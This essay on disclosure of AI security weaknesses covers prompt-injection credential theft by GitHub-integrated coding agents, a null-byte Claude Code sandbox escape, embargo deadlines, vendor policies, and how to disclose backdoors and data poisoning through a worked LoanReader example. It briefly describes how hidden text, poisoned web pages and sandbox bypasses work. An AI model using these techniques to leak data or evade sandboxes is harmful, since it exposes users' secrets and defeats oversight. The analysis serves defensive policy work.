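
| Agent | Report | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | 17 October 2025 | Fix and $100 reward, 25 November 2025 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | 29 October 2025 | $1,337 reward, 20 January 2026 |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | 8 February 2026 | Report reopened, fix and $500 reward, 4 March 2026 |

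None of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier, according to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026). Customers learned of the problem on 15 April 2026, from that article and from Guan's account, *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026). That was 141 days after Anthropic's fix and 42 days after GitHub's.

Guan told Lyons that some customers were still using a vulnerable version because they had pinned it, meaning they had set their systems to keep using it until someone changed the setting. Pinning protects a product from unexpected changes, but it also blocks automatic security fixes. A notice in November would have let these customers act sooner by updating, replacing any keys the agent could reach and searching old comments for leaked ones.

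*Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* reports in its headline that one vendor's system card had predicted the weakness. A general warning like that can help customers decide whether to use an agent on strangers' proposals, but it doesn't tell those already doing so whether a working attack exists or which version stops it.

### A second hole in the Claude Code sandbox

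Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, can run inside a sandbox that lets it contact only websites the user has approved. This limits the damage from prompt injection, because a hijacked assistant can't send stolen files to an unapproved address. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes two ways around this restriction. One was that the sandbox treated a setting meant to block all outgoing traffic as permission to allow all of it. Anthropic fixed this flaw, which has the identifier CVE-2025-66479, in November 2025.

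Guan found the second. It relied on a null byte, a character that some software treats as the end of a piece of text. An attacker could place one inside a website's name so that the sandbox approved the connection even though it went to the attacker's server. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Silently Fixed Claude Code Null-Byte Sandbox Escape* gives most of this timeline:

- 20 October 2025: the weakness first appears in Claude Code.
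- 27 March 2026: Anthropic adds a fix to its public code.
- 31 March: the fix reaches users in version 2.1.88.
- 3 April: Guan reports the weakness through HackerOne.
- Later: Guan publishes the details, and the press reports them.

According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*, Anthropic replied that it had found and fixed the problem before Guan's report arrived. The dates support this and show that Anthropic did not leave Guan's finding unaddressed. They don't explain why Anthropic left the fix out of its release notes and assigned the vulnerability no identifier, when the earlier vulnerability in the same sandbox had received one.

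Anyone could read the changed code, so the fix was not entirely secret. But an attacker has more reason than a busy customer to study code changes and work out what they repair. Customers who had postponed the update had no particular reason to hurry, and those who had relied on the sandbox for the previous five months had no reason to check their network records for connections it should have blocked.

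### A vulnerability that became a documented feature

Customers sometimes receive a warning that is later withdrawn. In 2026, an analysis of Claude Code's leaked source code reported three ways to make it run an attacker's commands. BeyondMachines' *Anthropic Claude Code leak reveals critical command injection vulnerabilities* listed all three as CVE-2026-35022, with a severity score of 9.8. It told users to update immediately and stop using authentication helpers, the add-ons that supply Claude Code with login details.

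The numbering authority that had issued the identifier later rejected it. Its reason, reproduced by the vulnerability database Vulners, was that the behaviour was intended, since Claude Code's help text already warns people to use its non-interactive mode only in folders they trust. This fits the CVE Program's rules, which let an authority decide that a well-documented and widely known default setting is not a vulnerability.

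A customer might reasonably find this unhelpful, because a company that automatically runs Claude Code on code from strangers faces the same danger whether it is catalogued as a vulnerability or a feature, and scanners normally ignore rejected records. The customer could have followed the help text from the start, but only if whoever set up the automation had read it.

### Do vendors fix AI weaknesses silently?

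Vendors do not always tell customers. The fixes to Anthropic's and GitHub's review agents and to the sandbox reached users without an advisory, and Google did not publish one for its agent either. These four cases involve three large vendors, but they all come from Guan and colleagues, who looked for a particular kind of weakness in coding tools, so they can't show how often vendors fail to tell customers.

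There is also plenty of evidence that vendors do give notice. Radical Notion's *Anthropic Vulnerabilities* counts 39 published CVE records for Anthropic since 2025, including one for a weakness that attackers are known to have exploited. The US National Vulnerability Database entry for a Claude Code flaw links to Anthropic's advisory and lists GitHub as the source of the weakness classification (NVD). Anthropic could therefore get CVE numbers through GitHub before it had the authority to assign them, so not having that authority doesn't explain the missing notices.

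The wording of some Anthropic advisories suggests why a vendor might think a notice unnecessary. One, listed in GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code package*, describes a flaw that let an attacker read a file and send it elsewhere, and says that users on standard automatic updates had already received the fix. Anthropic published this advisory anyway, but if nearly everyone updates automatically, most people who see an advisory no longer need to install anything.

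To measure how often vendors fix weaknesses without telling customers, researchers would need to know how many weaknesses were fixed in total, but outsiders usually see only the ones vendors disclose. Larger studies of the CVE catalogue have the same limitation. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) analysed AI-related records from 2021 to 2025, but it couldn't include weaknesses that had no record. Hosted services are even harder to study, because there is no public code or installed version to compare before and after a fix.

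AI companies face firmer expectations when they find weaknesses in other people's software. Under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a six-month trial, any public disclosure that meets the programme's criteria should get an identifier, whatever its severity. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of the weaknesses its models have found in open-source projects. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, who had patched 629. For findings it can't yet describe, it publishes a hash that outsiders can check against the details later. A vendor could keep a similar record of fixes to its own products, so that customers could see how many it never announced.

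### Is there any point in a notice after the fix?

One argument against notifying customers when a vendor repairs a hosted service is that they all get the fix at once and have nothing to install. Another is that security teams already receive more notices than they can read. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), the engineer Jerry Gamblin counts an average of 174 new CVE records a day in early 2026, up from 132 in 2025. Earlier minutes of the CVE Board refer to records of fixes that require no customer action as "no-action CVEs" and include a proposal for a conference panel about them.

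EchoLeak's record shows how records of already-fixed weaknesses can clutter a customer's systems. In November 2026, about 18 months after Microsoft completed the fix, EPSS, an automated forecasting score, still gave EchoLeak a 7.2% chance of exploitation within 30 days, according to GCVE. That was higher than the score for about 94% of vulnerabilities. A security team that sorted its work by EPSS would have found EchoLeak near the top of its list, even though the team could do nothing about it.

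But this is mainly a problem with how tools sort records. A scanner can use the hosted-service tag to keep EchoLeak off the list of software to patch and put it on a separate list of past exposures to investigate.

Customers need that second list because a fix stops future attacks without undoing earlier ones. Suppose LoanReader leaked applicants' data from 3 February to 28 April, while the bank processed 900 loan files. If the vendor gives the bank those dates and explains the hidden white text, the bank can search the 900 PDFs for it, which it would otherwise have no reason to do. It might find four files with the text, read LoanReader's summaries of them and discover that one summary contains another applicant's income. The bank can then warn that applicant and decide whether it has to notify a regulator.

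The vendor could do some of this search itself, since it runs the servers. If it has complete records and finds that only two banks received such files, a private message to those two may be more useful than a public advisory. But vendors often delete customers' files after a set period or promise not to read them, and then they can't tell who was affected. They can still report that they have seen no sign of misuse, but they can't rule it out.

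The bank could not have done its search with a CVE record alone. EchoLeak's CVE record lacks the date the exposure began and a description of the malicious emails, so a company that wanted to check its old mail had to use Aim Labs' report.

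## How long should a weakness stay secret?

EchoLeak stayed secret for about five months, until Microsoft had fixed it. Many researchers set a deadline after which they will publish whether or not the vendor has finished its fix. This gives the vendor time to write and test the fix, and puts it under pressure to finish. Without a deadline, the vendor loses little by waiting, because customers can't complain about a weakness they have never heard of. A later deadline gives the vendor more time but puts it under less pressure.

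### The 90-day convention

The usual compromise is 90 days. The business newsletter Tech Brew reports that in 2015 Google applied a rigid 90-day rule and published a Microsoft vulnerability before Microsoft could patch it. Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha" moment. Google had a reason to be rigid, since a deadline that moves whenever a vendor asks puts no pressure on vendors, but publishing before the patch was ready put Microsoft's customers at risk.

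A 90-day embargo protects people only if no attacker finds the same weakness in the meantime. Suppose attackers have a fixed chance *p* of finding it in any 30 days. Their chance of finding it within *d* days is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*d*/30). The three values of *p* below are invented for illustration.

| Chance in any 30 days | Within 30 days | Within 45 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.5% | 3% |
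| 10% | 10% | 15% | 27% |
| 40% | 40% | 54% | 78% |

At the lowest rate, cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 reduces the risk by only two percentage points, which hardly justifies rushing a repair. At the highest rate, the weakness will probably not stay secret for 90 days.

How long a weakness should stay secret depends partly on how hard it was to find. In the mailing-list exchange about AI-written reports, Jeremy Stanley was tempted to assume that others could easily rediscover anything found with a language model, which would make embargoes pointless. Dahlman replied that it matters whether someone found the bug with a small free model on a desktop computer or Anthropic spent tens of thousands of dollars on computing to find it.

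The table leaves out the effect of publishing the bug at the deadline. Suppose the repair takes 60 days whatever the deadline. With a 90-day deadline and the 10% rate, attackers have a 19% chance of finding the bug before the fix is ready. With a 30-day deadline, the bug is public for 30 days before the fix is ready. A shorter deadline therefore reduces the risk only if it speeds up the repair, or if attackers probably already know about the bug and publication mainly helps defenders.

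### How quickly do others find the same bug?

Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but it has not published a rate. The best-documented recent case involves PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, and another firm, Wiz, independently found and reported that flaw and a second one. The case shows that two teams can find the same bug, but because both firms were trying to help, it doesn't show how often one of the teams is hostile.

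A fix can also reveal the weakness it repairs. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, describes fixing a flaw in an open-source web library. Minutes after the proposed fix became visible, the logs of Madhavapeddy's own web server showed someone probing for exactly that kind of flaw, though the timing could be a coincidence. In a separate test, Madhavapeddy found that AI agents could work out the attack from only a rough idea of what the bug was about.

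Google's figures suggest that a vulnerability is more dangerous after it is published than before. Greig (2026) summarises a September report by Google's threat intelligence group, which counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. The researchers attribute the rise mainly to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws, rather than to a surge in flaws that attackers found first. They think attackers may find it easier to have AI compare patches and read announcements than to search for new bugs. After an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software, one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups had joined in within a week.

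Attackers find some weaknesses before vendors do. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first attacker the company has seen with an exploit it believes AI helped develop for a previously unknown weakness. But the case for shorter embargoes depends on attackers finding the same bugs during the embargo, and there is still little public evidence that they do. There is much stronger evidence that attackers move fast once a patch or an announcement is out.

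### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

On 16 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would shorten the deadlines it sets for other companies and open-source projects. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old norms were based on the assumptions that people would write fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug. Anthropic argues that neither still holds, because models can now help with the fixes too.

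| Period | Reports before 1 January 2027 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to publication, high or critical severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Report to publication, other weaknesses | 90 days | 45 days |
| Report to involving an outside coordinator, if nobody replies | 30 days | 15 days |
| Patch to full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Report to publication, if attackers are already using the weakness | 7 days | 7 days |

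Suppose Anthropic reports a high-severity bug to an open-source project on 4 January 2027. If nobody replies, Anthropic will aim to involve a coordinator such as CERT/CC on 19 January and publish on 3 February. Under the old policy, it would have waited until 4 April. If the maintainers instead release a patch on 25 January, Anthropic can announce the weakness then but would normally hold back the full technical details until 24 February to give users time to install it.

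The deadlines are flexible. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension for maintainers making progress. Anthropic will negotiate a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. It also generally accepts the maintainer's view of a bug's severity, so a maintainer who rates a serious bug as moderate could gain 15 days.

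The new deadlines don't cover AI findings that no person has reviewed, including those from Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that Anthropic has not said which deadline applies to those findings.

The deadline also runs from when Anthropic reports a bug, not when its model finds it. By 2 November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of those reviewed. Some of the rest are duplicates or bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, but Anthropic acknowledges that it has many real ones it lacks the capacity to report. No deadline applies to these unreported bugs, and they too are at risk if other models are likely to find them.

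Anthropic has not always enforced its own deadlines. It still hasn't published some high- and critical-severity reports that are more than 90 days old, and is giving the software's maintainers another 30 days before it does. The security company VulnCheck had earlier complained that ten findings were still unpublished after the 90-day limit. The delay may have protected users of unpatched software, but maintainers who have seen one deadline pass without consequence have less reason to take the next one seriously.

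### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI sets no fixed deadline for publishing weaknesses it finds in other people's software. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it usually publishes only with the vendor's or maintainer's consent. It may publish without consent, for example if attackers are using the weakness, the vendor can't be reached, or the vendor has not acted diligently.

In October 2026, after the PHP flaws, OpenAI proposed a more detailed process for critical weaknesses in widely used software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

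1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the bug and test a fix, using the strongest AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that can protect many users get a head start. A hosting company might test a temporary defence, for instance.
3. The responders bring in governments.
4. Maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and help people install it.

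The group reconsiders the timetable if attackers start using the flaw, if word of it leaks or if the repair stalls. OpenAI has asked maintainers and others how long flaws should stay secret.

The PHP embargo ran from August to 21 October, well beyond the 44 days Anthropic's new policy would normally allow with an extension. In *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, Krazit (2026) calls the process a model in some ways but writes that it broke down at release. Companies around the world rushed to patch, and many sites went offline in advance as a precaution. Each stage of the plan adds people who could leak the secret, and OpenAI concedes that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability."

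The two companies' approaches may often produce similar disclosure dates, because Anthropic can grant exceptions and OpenAI can publish without consent. The main difference is that if nobody acts, a weakness becomes public under Anthropic's policy but stays private under OpenAI's until OpenAI decides otherwise.

### Objections from open-source maintainers

A finder's deadline applies to the maintainers, but they are only the first of several groups that have to act. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) argues that the main challenge with a serious flaw is to give maintainers, distributors and operators clear information and enough time to protect their users. A distributor may have to adapt a patch to five-year-old versions, and a hospital may have to test the patch before installing it. Fox's *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (2026),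 written for the software company Red Hat, makes the related argument that the speed of AI can't replace a process based on people and trust.

Dahlman argues that any change to embargoes must account for how far fixing bugs lags behind finding them, and that abandoning embargoes would interrupt maintainers more often without getting fixes out. Anthropic's figures give this some support. By early November, maintainers had acknowledged about 71% of its reports but patched only about 12%. Many of the reports were recent, so the final share patched will be higher, but under a 30-day rule a lot of serious bugs could become public before anyone has fixed them.

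Hurried patching also carries risks. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, list mid-November outages that press reports linked to hurried patching at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US aviation regulator and the NSA. Few open-source projects could hire 1,000 contractors to patch bugs that Anthropic's Mythos model had found, as Hendrix and Faler report Bank of America did.

Anthropic responds by helping with the work. It includes a suggested patch where it can, agrees on a pace before sending one project many reports, and offers maintainers free scanning and free use of its models. This should make fixes quicker to write, but it helps the distributor and the hospital much less. Open source also has short embargoes already, and the mailing lists that Dahlman and Stanley use limit them to 14 days.

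Madhavapeddy raises the opposite objection, that conventional embargoes no longer gain any time. That is too strong as a general rule, since the PHP flaws stayed largely secret for two months. The objection is more convincing for the period after a patch is released, because if attackers can work out the bug from the patch, withholding the technical details for another 30 days may mainly hinder defenders who want to check whether they have been attacked. Anthropic's policy allows earlier publication where it would help defenders stop an ongoing attack.

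### Lattice cryptography: a weakness nobody could patch in a month

Some weaknesses are in a method that thousands of products share, so no single vendor can fix them. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results. One paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The main result is an algorithm that would let a quantum computer solve certain lattice problems much faster than expected.

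The Cryptography Incident Review Group examined the work. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) is dated November, so the panel must have had the results by the day of publication. The panel found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two US standards that companies are adopting. It expects the attack to improve, but advised companies to keep switching to the new standards. Three days after publication, NIST said in its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

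A 30-day or 90-day embargo would have been too short for repair, because replacing an encryption standard takes years. A short delay still allowed time to assess the attack. Companies could then learn on the day they read about it that their encryption was not broken, so they had no reason to panic and stop switching standards.

The same week brought an example of the opposite choice, when US officials urged a faster move away from current encryption because of still unpublished discoveries, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's NCSC said the discoveries were separate from Anthropic's work, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). Withholding the details keeps the weakness secret, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how urgent the advice is.

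### Deadlines for weaknesses inside a model

The LoanReader leak has two causes, and a deadline suits only one of them. The application gave the model access to other applicants' files, and engineers can correct that within days. The model also sometimes obeys hidden text, and a researcher who waits for a complete fix may never publish.

The deadline could instead apply to work the vendor can finish. Within 30 days, the vendor could close off the other files, add whatever safeguards it has, and measure how often the attack still works. If the success rate has fallen from 15% to 1%, the researcher can publish that figure with the finding, and the bank can decide whether 1% is acceptable.

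A long embargo on prompt injection achieves little. Attackers already know that hidden text can mislead a model, so the only secret is the particular wording or trick. The AI Security Institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, so other skilled teams could probably find something similar. The vendor may also replace the model before a 90-day embargo ends, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1 after ten weeks. The finder then needs to test the attack on the new model, because the case should stay open if the attack still works.

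Rediscovery works differently for a backdoor. A bank or a rival researcher is unlikely to find an odd invoice code by chance, but the attacker who planted it already knows it. Keeping the code secret stops imitators from using it but doesn't stop that attacker. A vendor that confirms the backdoor from the hacked accounting page therefore has good reason not to publish the code for a few weeks while it retrains the model, but no good reason to let the bank keep approving invoices without help during that time. If the vendor hosts the model, it could also block the code on its servers the same day.

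A suspected backdoor needs a separate, earlier reporting deadline, because no scan can prove that a model is clean and testing could take months. The vendor could promise to report its findings after, say, 14 days, even if it still doesn't know whether the backdoor exists. For an open-weight model, publishing the trigger may never be safe, because old copies will stay in use. The finder can only choose a date that gives users who pay attention a fair chance to switch.

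### The deadlines vendors accept for themselves

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives outsiders who report weaknesses in its own products a fixed date after which they may publish.

| Vendor | When it finds a weakness in someone else's software | When an outsider finds a weakness in its products |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publishes after 30 or 45 days, with exceptions, from January 2027 | Outsider stays silent until Anthropic gives written notice |
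| OpenAI | No fixed date; may publish without consent in some cases | Report stays private until a fix or "sufficient mitigation", then the two sides agree on a date |

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and to work quickly towards publication. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But researchers may not reveal even that a weakness exists until they receive written notice, and the policy sets no deadline for that notice. Anthropic's bug bounty has the same condition. Researchers may report similar weaknesses to other companies.

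The policy also excludes adversarial testing of Anthropic's models. The company welcomes reports of jailbreaks at a separate email address, but the policy gives no timetable for handling them. OpenAI has opened a safety bounty that accepts reports of prompt injections that reliably hijack a user's agent (OpenAI), so researchers can now be paid for reporting some weaknesses in model behaviour. For security reports in general, OpenAI does not specify who decides when a mitigation is "sufficient".

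A vendor can fix a hosted service for every customer at once, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. This favours a short deadline, although vendors could defend the difference by arguing that a weakness in a hosted service also exposes every customer at once. They could also argue that model behaviour is hard to repair. That is a fair reason for exceptions, but Anthropic's policy for other people's software already allows them for difficult repairs.

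The missing date matters most to a researcher whose report Anthropic doesn't act on. Anthropic generally presumes good faith only in researchers who follow its rules, including its rule on secrecy, so someone who publishes after 90 days without an answer risks losing safe harbour. An open-source maintainer, who may be an unpaid volunteer, will have 30 days to fix a serious bug that Anthropic reports. Anthropic could accept the same 30- and 45-day limits, with the same exceptions, for the reports it receives.

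## How much detail should a vendor give, and to whom?

A deadline sets when a weakness becomes public, but the vendor still has to decide how much detail to give. Saying "Our model could be poisoned" gives an attacker no help and the bank very little. Publishing the filter's rules and a full list of the web pages in the training data would let outsiders check much of what the vendor claims, but it would also show an attacker where to post text and how to word it to get past the filter.

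### Reasons to give detail

The bank can take precautions only against risks it knows about. If the vendor warns it specifically about backdoors, it has a reason to check ratings and keep logs. The bank can't act on a statement that the vendor takes data integrity seriously.

Outsiders can also check a detailed claim. If a vendor says it logs every page it collects, they can ask for the collection date of one page and see whether the vendor has it.

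Publicity can also speed up repairs. Economists have modelled this since the early 2000s, and Shostack, in *Towards an Economic Analysis of Disclosure*, points to a model with separate roles for well-meaning and malicious finders. Ashish Arora and colleagues later measured the effect for ordinary software, reporting in 2010 that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. But an earlier study by Arora and two other colleagues found that a patch for a previously unknown weakness set off a spike in attacks.

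When Anthropic published the 250-document experiment, it accepted that the result might encourage attackers. It still judged poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text before the vendor inspects the data and tests the model. That is a good reason to disclose that the attack works, but a weaker reason to publish how a particular vendor inspects its data, because an attacker who reads the method first can write text to evade it.

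### Reasons to hold back

Carlini and colleagues showed that ordinary documentation can guide an attack. Published image addresses and the order in which Wikipedia is copied gave them enough information to plan one. The fixes they recommended would still leave the datasets open and that information public.

Some defences are harder to publish safely, because attackers can practise against a detector if they have a copy of it. The paper on Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, reports that once Grover's detector had removed the articles it could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to detect. A backdoor scanner could have the same problem.

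Vendors also withhold details to protect their business. Peter Swire's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* treats this motive as separate from security. The distinction matters to customers because the two motives call for different responses. A confidentiality agreement with the customer may solve the problem if a vendor is keeping its mix of training data from competitors, but if it is keeping a filter's settings from attackers, every extra reader adds some risk.

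Evidence of a weakness can also contain other people's data. The researcher's report on the LoanReader leak includes summaries that show what may be a real applicant's income, and publishing them in full would expose that information again.

Finally, nobody can take back a published detail. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test of how well models resist known jailbreaks, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause rather than the typical harm.

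### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

People who favour openness often cite Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who published rules for military ciphers in 1883. One rule, now known by the slogan "no security through obscurity", was that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy has everything except the key.

Kerckhoffs wanted designers to assume that the enemy knows the method, but his rule does not require them to publish it. The rule also relies on keys being easy to change. An army that loses a key can issue another, but a vendor whose filter let poisoned text through has to retrain the model. The vendor should therefore build defences that would still work if its filter leaked, but it may still decide not to publish the filter.

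Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, asked when openness helps. Open-source programmers gain from it because outsiders find and fix faults in their code, while an army gains little by publishing a map of its land mines. One factor in the model is how much an attacker learns from each attempt, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004). If attackers learn a lot, they will soon work out the defence anyway, so secrecy delays them only briefly.

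By this measure, prompt injection and poisoning call for different levels of disclosure. Someone who hides text in a PDF can see the result within seconds and try again, so a vendor gains little by concealing how its injection safeguards work in general. Someone who poisons a web page may wait months for the next model, and even then a failed trigger doesn't show whether the crawler missed the page, the filter removed it or later training erased its effect. Keeping the filter secret is more useful in this case, because publishing it would let the attacker test drafts privately, as Graf and colleagues did with an open filtering pipeline.

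A vendor can disclose some details and withhold others, though Swire's question can make disclosure sound like a yes-or-no choice. In a mailing-list reply, *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, Byrden (2004) objected that supporters of disclosure don't recommend disclosing everything. For example, a vendor can disclose that it filters web pages but keep the settings private.

### When publication helps attackers more

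In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared misuse. It called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Critics borrowed arguments from software security, saying that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether those arguments hold for AI research.

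To judge how much publication helps attackers, they ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether attackers could use it. Publication helps attackers most in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", where attackers are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves. Ready-made code helps less skilled attackers most, while an original insight may help the more skilled.

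How much disclosure helps defenders depends partly on whether they already know of the problem, how many more people will work on it, whether a good fix exists and how hard the fix is to spread. Disclosure usually helps more with software because a patch can remove the fault and reach users over the internet. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible.

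Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone.

That reason applies only partly to a poisoned model. A hosted model is more like the software case, and an open-weight model is more like the master key. Maple and colleagues also see more danger in publishing attacks on open-weight models, which nobody can patch centrally.

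The framework covers only security, and Shevlane and Dafoe note that openness has other benefits, such as letting outsiders hold AI labs to account. A vendor therefore can't justify secrecy with the framework alone. They also reject the excuse that someone else will publish soon anyway, and say a researcher should instead ask what rule the whole field ought to follow.

### Four tests for each item

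These arguments suggest four questions for a vendor to ask about each piece of information:

1. Can the customer act on it?
2. Does it help an attacker who doesn't already have it?
3. Is there a fix, and can it reach everyone affected?
4. How many people would receive it?

A vendor can't keep a secret among thousands of customers, so it should send all of them only information it would accept being made public. A notice to all customers is still worth sending because few of them will check a public page every week.

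| Item | Can the bank act on it? | Does it help an attacker? | Is there a fix? | Suitable audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoanReader trains on web pages | Yes, by checking its output | No, attackers already assume so | No complete one | Public |
| Whether the vendor logs each page | Yes, when choosing a vendor | Very little | The vendor can start a log | Public |
| How many planted backdoors the scanner finds | Yes, by deciding how far to trust a clean scan | A little | A better scanner, perhaps | All customers |
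| Whether a named page was used in training | Yes, if the page is suspect | Yes, if the attacker wrote the page | Retraining | A customer with a reason to ask |
| Exact filter and scanner settings | No | Yes, a lot | New settings protect only later models | Independent assessor |
| The trigger of a confirmed backdoor, before repair | Yes, by searching its files | Yes, a lot | Blocking the trigger, then retraining | Very few people until the repair |

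The fourth row is easy to get wrong because a public search page for the training log would be convenient for researchers but would also let attackers check which of their poisoned pages had reached the model. The vendor could instead answer questions only about pages that someone has reason to suspect, and watch for customers who ask about a large number of pages.

When a piece of information would help the bank and an attacker equally, the vendor can often tell the bank what precautions to take without revealing how to carry out the attack. For a confirmed backdoor, the vendor would warn the bank about invoices immediately, then share the exact code after the repair so that the bank can search old invoices for it. The vendor should also consider the scale of the possible harm, since a detail that might expose a few loan summaries needs less protection than one that could help an attacker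 take over thousands of computers.

### What LoanReader's vendor could write

Suppose LoanReader 2.1 has the ingredients listed in the earlier bill of materials. On its public page, the vendor could write:

"We built LoanReader 2.1 on another company's open-weight model. We trained it further on web pages collected in April 2026 and on 40,000 example conversations from a contractor. An attacker could have poisoned any of these. We log the address, date and hash of every page we use, but we have no such log for the original model. We scan each version for backdoors, but no scan can rule one out. A backdoor could make LoanReader misjudge a file that contains a particular phrase, so we recommend that a person approve any decision that moves money. If you suspect that someone has tampered with a web page, you can send us its address and the dates, even if you can't show that it affected LoanReader."

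Before it buys anything, the bank can compare the statement with a rival's, budget for loan officers' time, and ask the original model's developer its question about page logs. If it later reads that someone hacked an accounting-template site from March to May, it will see that April falls within those dates and contact the vendor.

The notice to all customers can be more specific about the version they use:

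"We released version 2.1 on 14 July 2026. To test our scanner, we planted 100 backdoors in copies of the model. The scanner found 45 of the 50 triggered by a fixed phrase and 6 of the 50 triggered by a topic. It found none in version 2.1 itself. We ask you to keep your loan files and LoanReader's answers for 12 months, so that you can search them if we identify a trigger. You can stay on version 2.0 until 30 September while you test the new one. If we confirm that poisoned data affected a version you have used, we will write to you within 72 hours. We attach our answers to customers' security questions."

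The scanner missed 44 of the 50 topic-based backdoors, so a clean scan isn't a reason for the bank to relax its checks. An attacker could also learn from the notice that topics work better than phrases as triggers, but published research already suggests this. If the bank keeps files for 12 months, it would hold borrowers' personal data for longer and would need to show a good reason for doing so.

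Suppose the bank then asks about the hacked page on 14 September and includes the odd invoice code from the researcher's report. The vendor could reply under a confidentiality agreement:

"We collected that page on 2 April and used it to train version 2.1. We are testing the invoice code and will report to you by 28 September, even if we haven't finished. Until then, please don't rely on LoanReader to approve invoices. We enclose 50 randomly chosen log entries, the full scan report and a general description of our filters. You may share this letter with your regulator, your auditors and CERT/CC."

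The bank can stop automatic approvals the same day and run its own test by putting the code into copies of old invoices. It can also check that the scan report covers version 2.1, and ask for the stored text of a few of the 50 pages to see whether the hashes match.

The vendor should also say what it is keeping back:

"We do not release our filter settings, the triggers we use to test our scanner, the full list of pages, or any customer's files. An independent assessor has examined the first three and published a summary."

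The settings would help an attacker get past the filter, and the page list would show which sites the vendor may visit again. The test triggers need protection because the vendor's engineers or the scanner's supplier could tune the scanner to find those 100 triggers, making it look better than it is. Maple and colleagues keep their attack prompts private partly for this reason. The bank can't use any of these items directly, but knowing that they exist lets it ask what the assessor checked.

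### Mitigations the vendor could propose

A warning is more useful if it includes precautions, as the UK government's Code recommends. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) offers some in its guidance on AI supply chains, which is backed by agencies in seven other countries.

| Proposed mitigation | What the bank would do | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on clean data | Ask how often a planted backdoor still works afterwards | Some backdoors survive |
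| Human approval | Have an officer check each rating and payment | Officers may stop looking closely after thousands of correct answers |
| Monitoring of inputs and outputs | Flag ratings that differ sharply from those of similar files | One bad rating can look ordinary |
| Comparison with a second model | Send disagreements to an officer | Both models may have learned from the same poisoned page |
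| Return to an earlier version | Keep a tested version approved for use | The earlier version may have the same backdoor |

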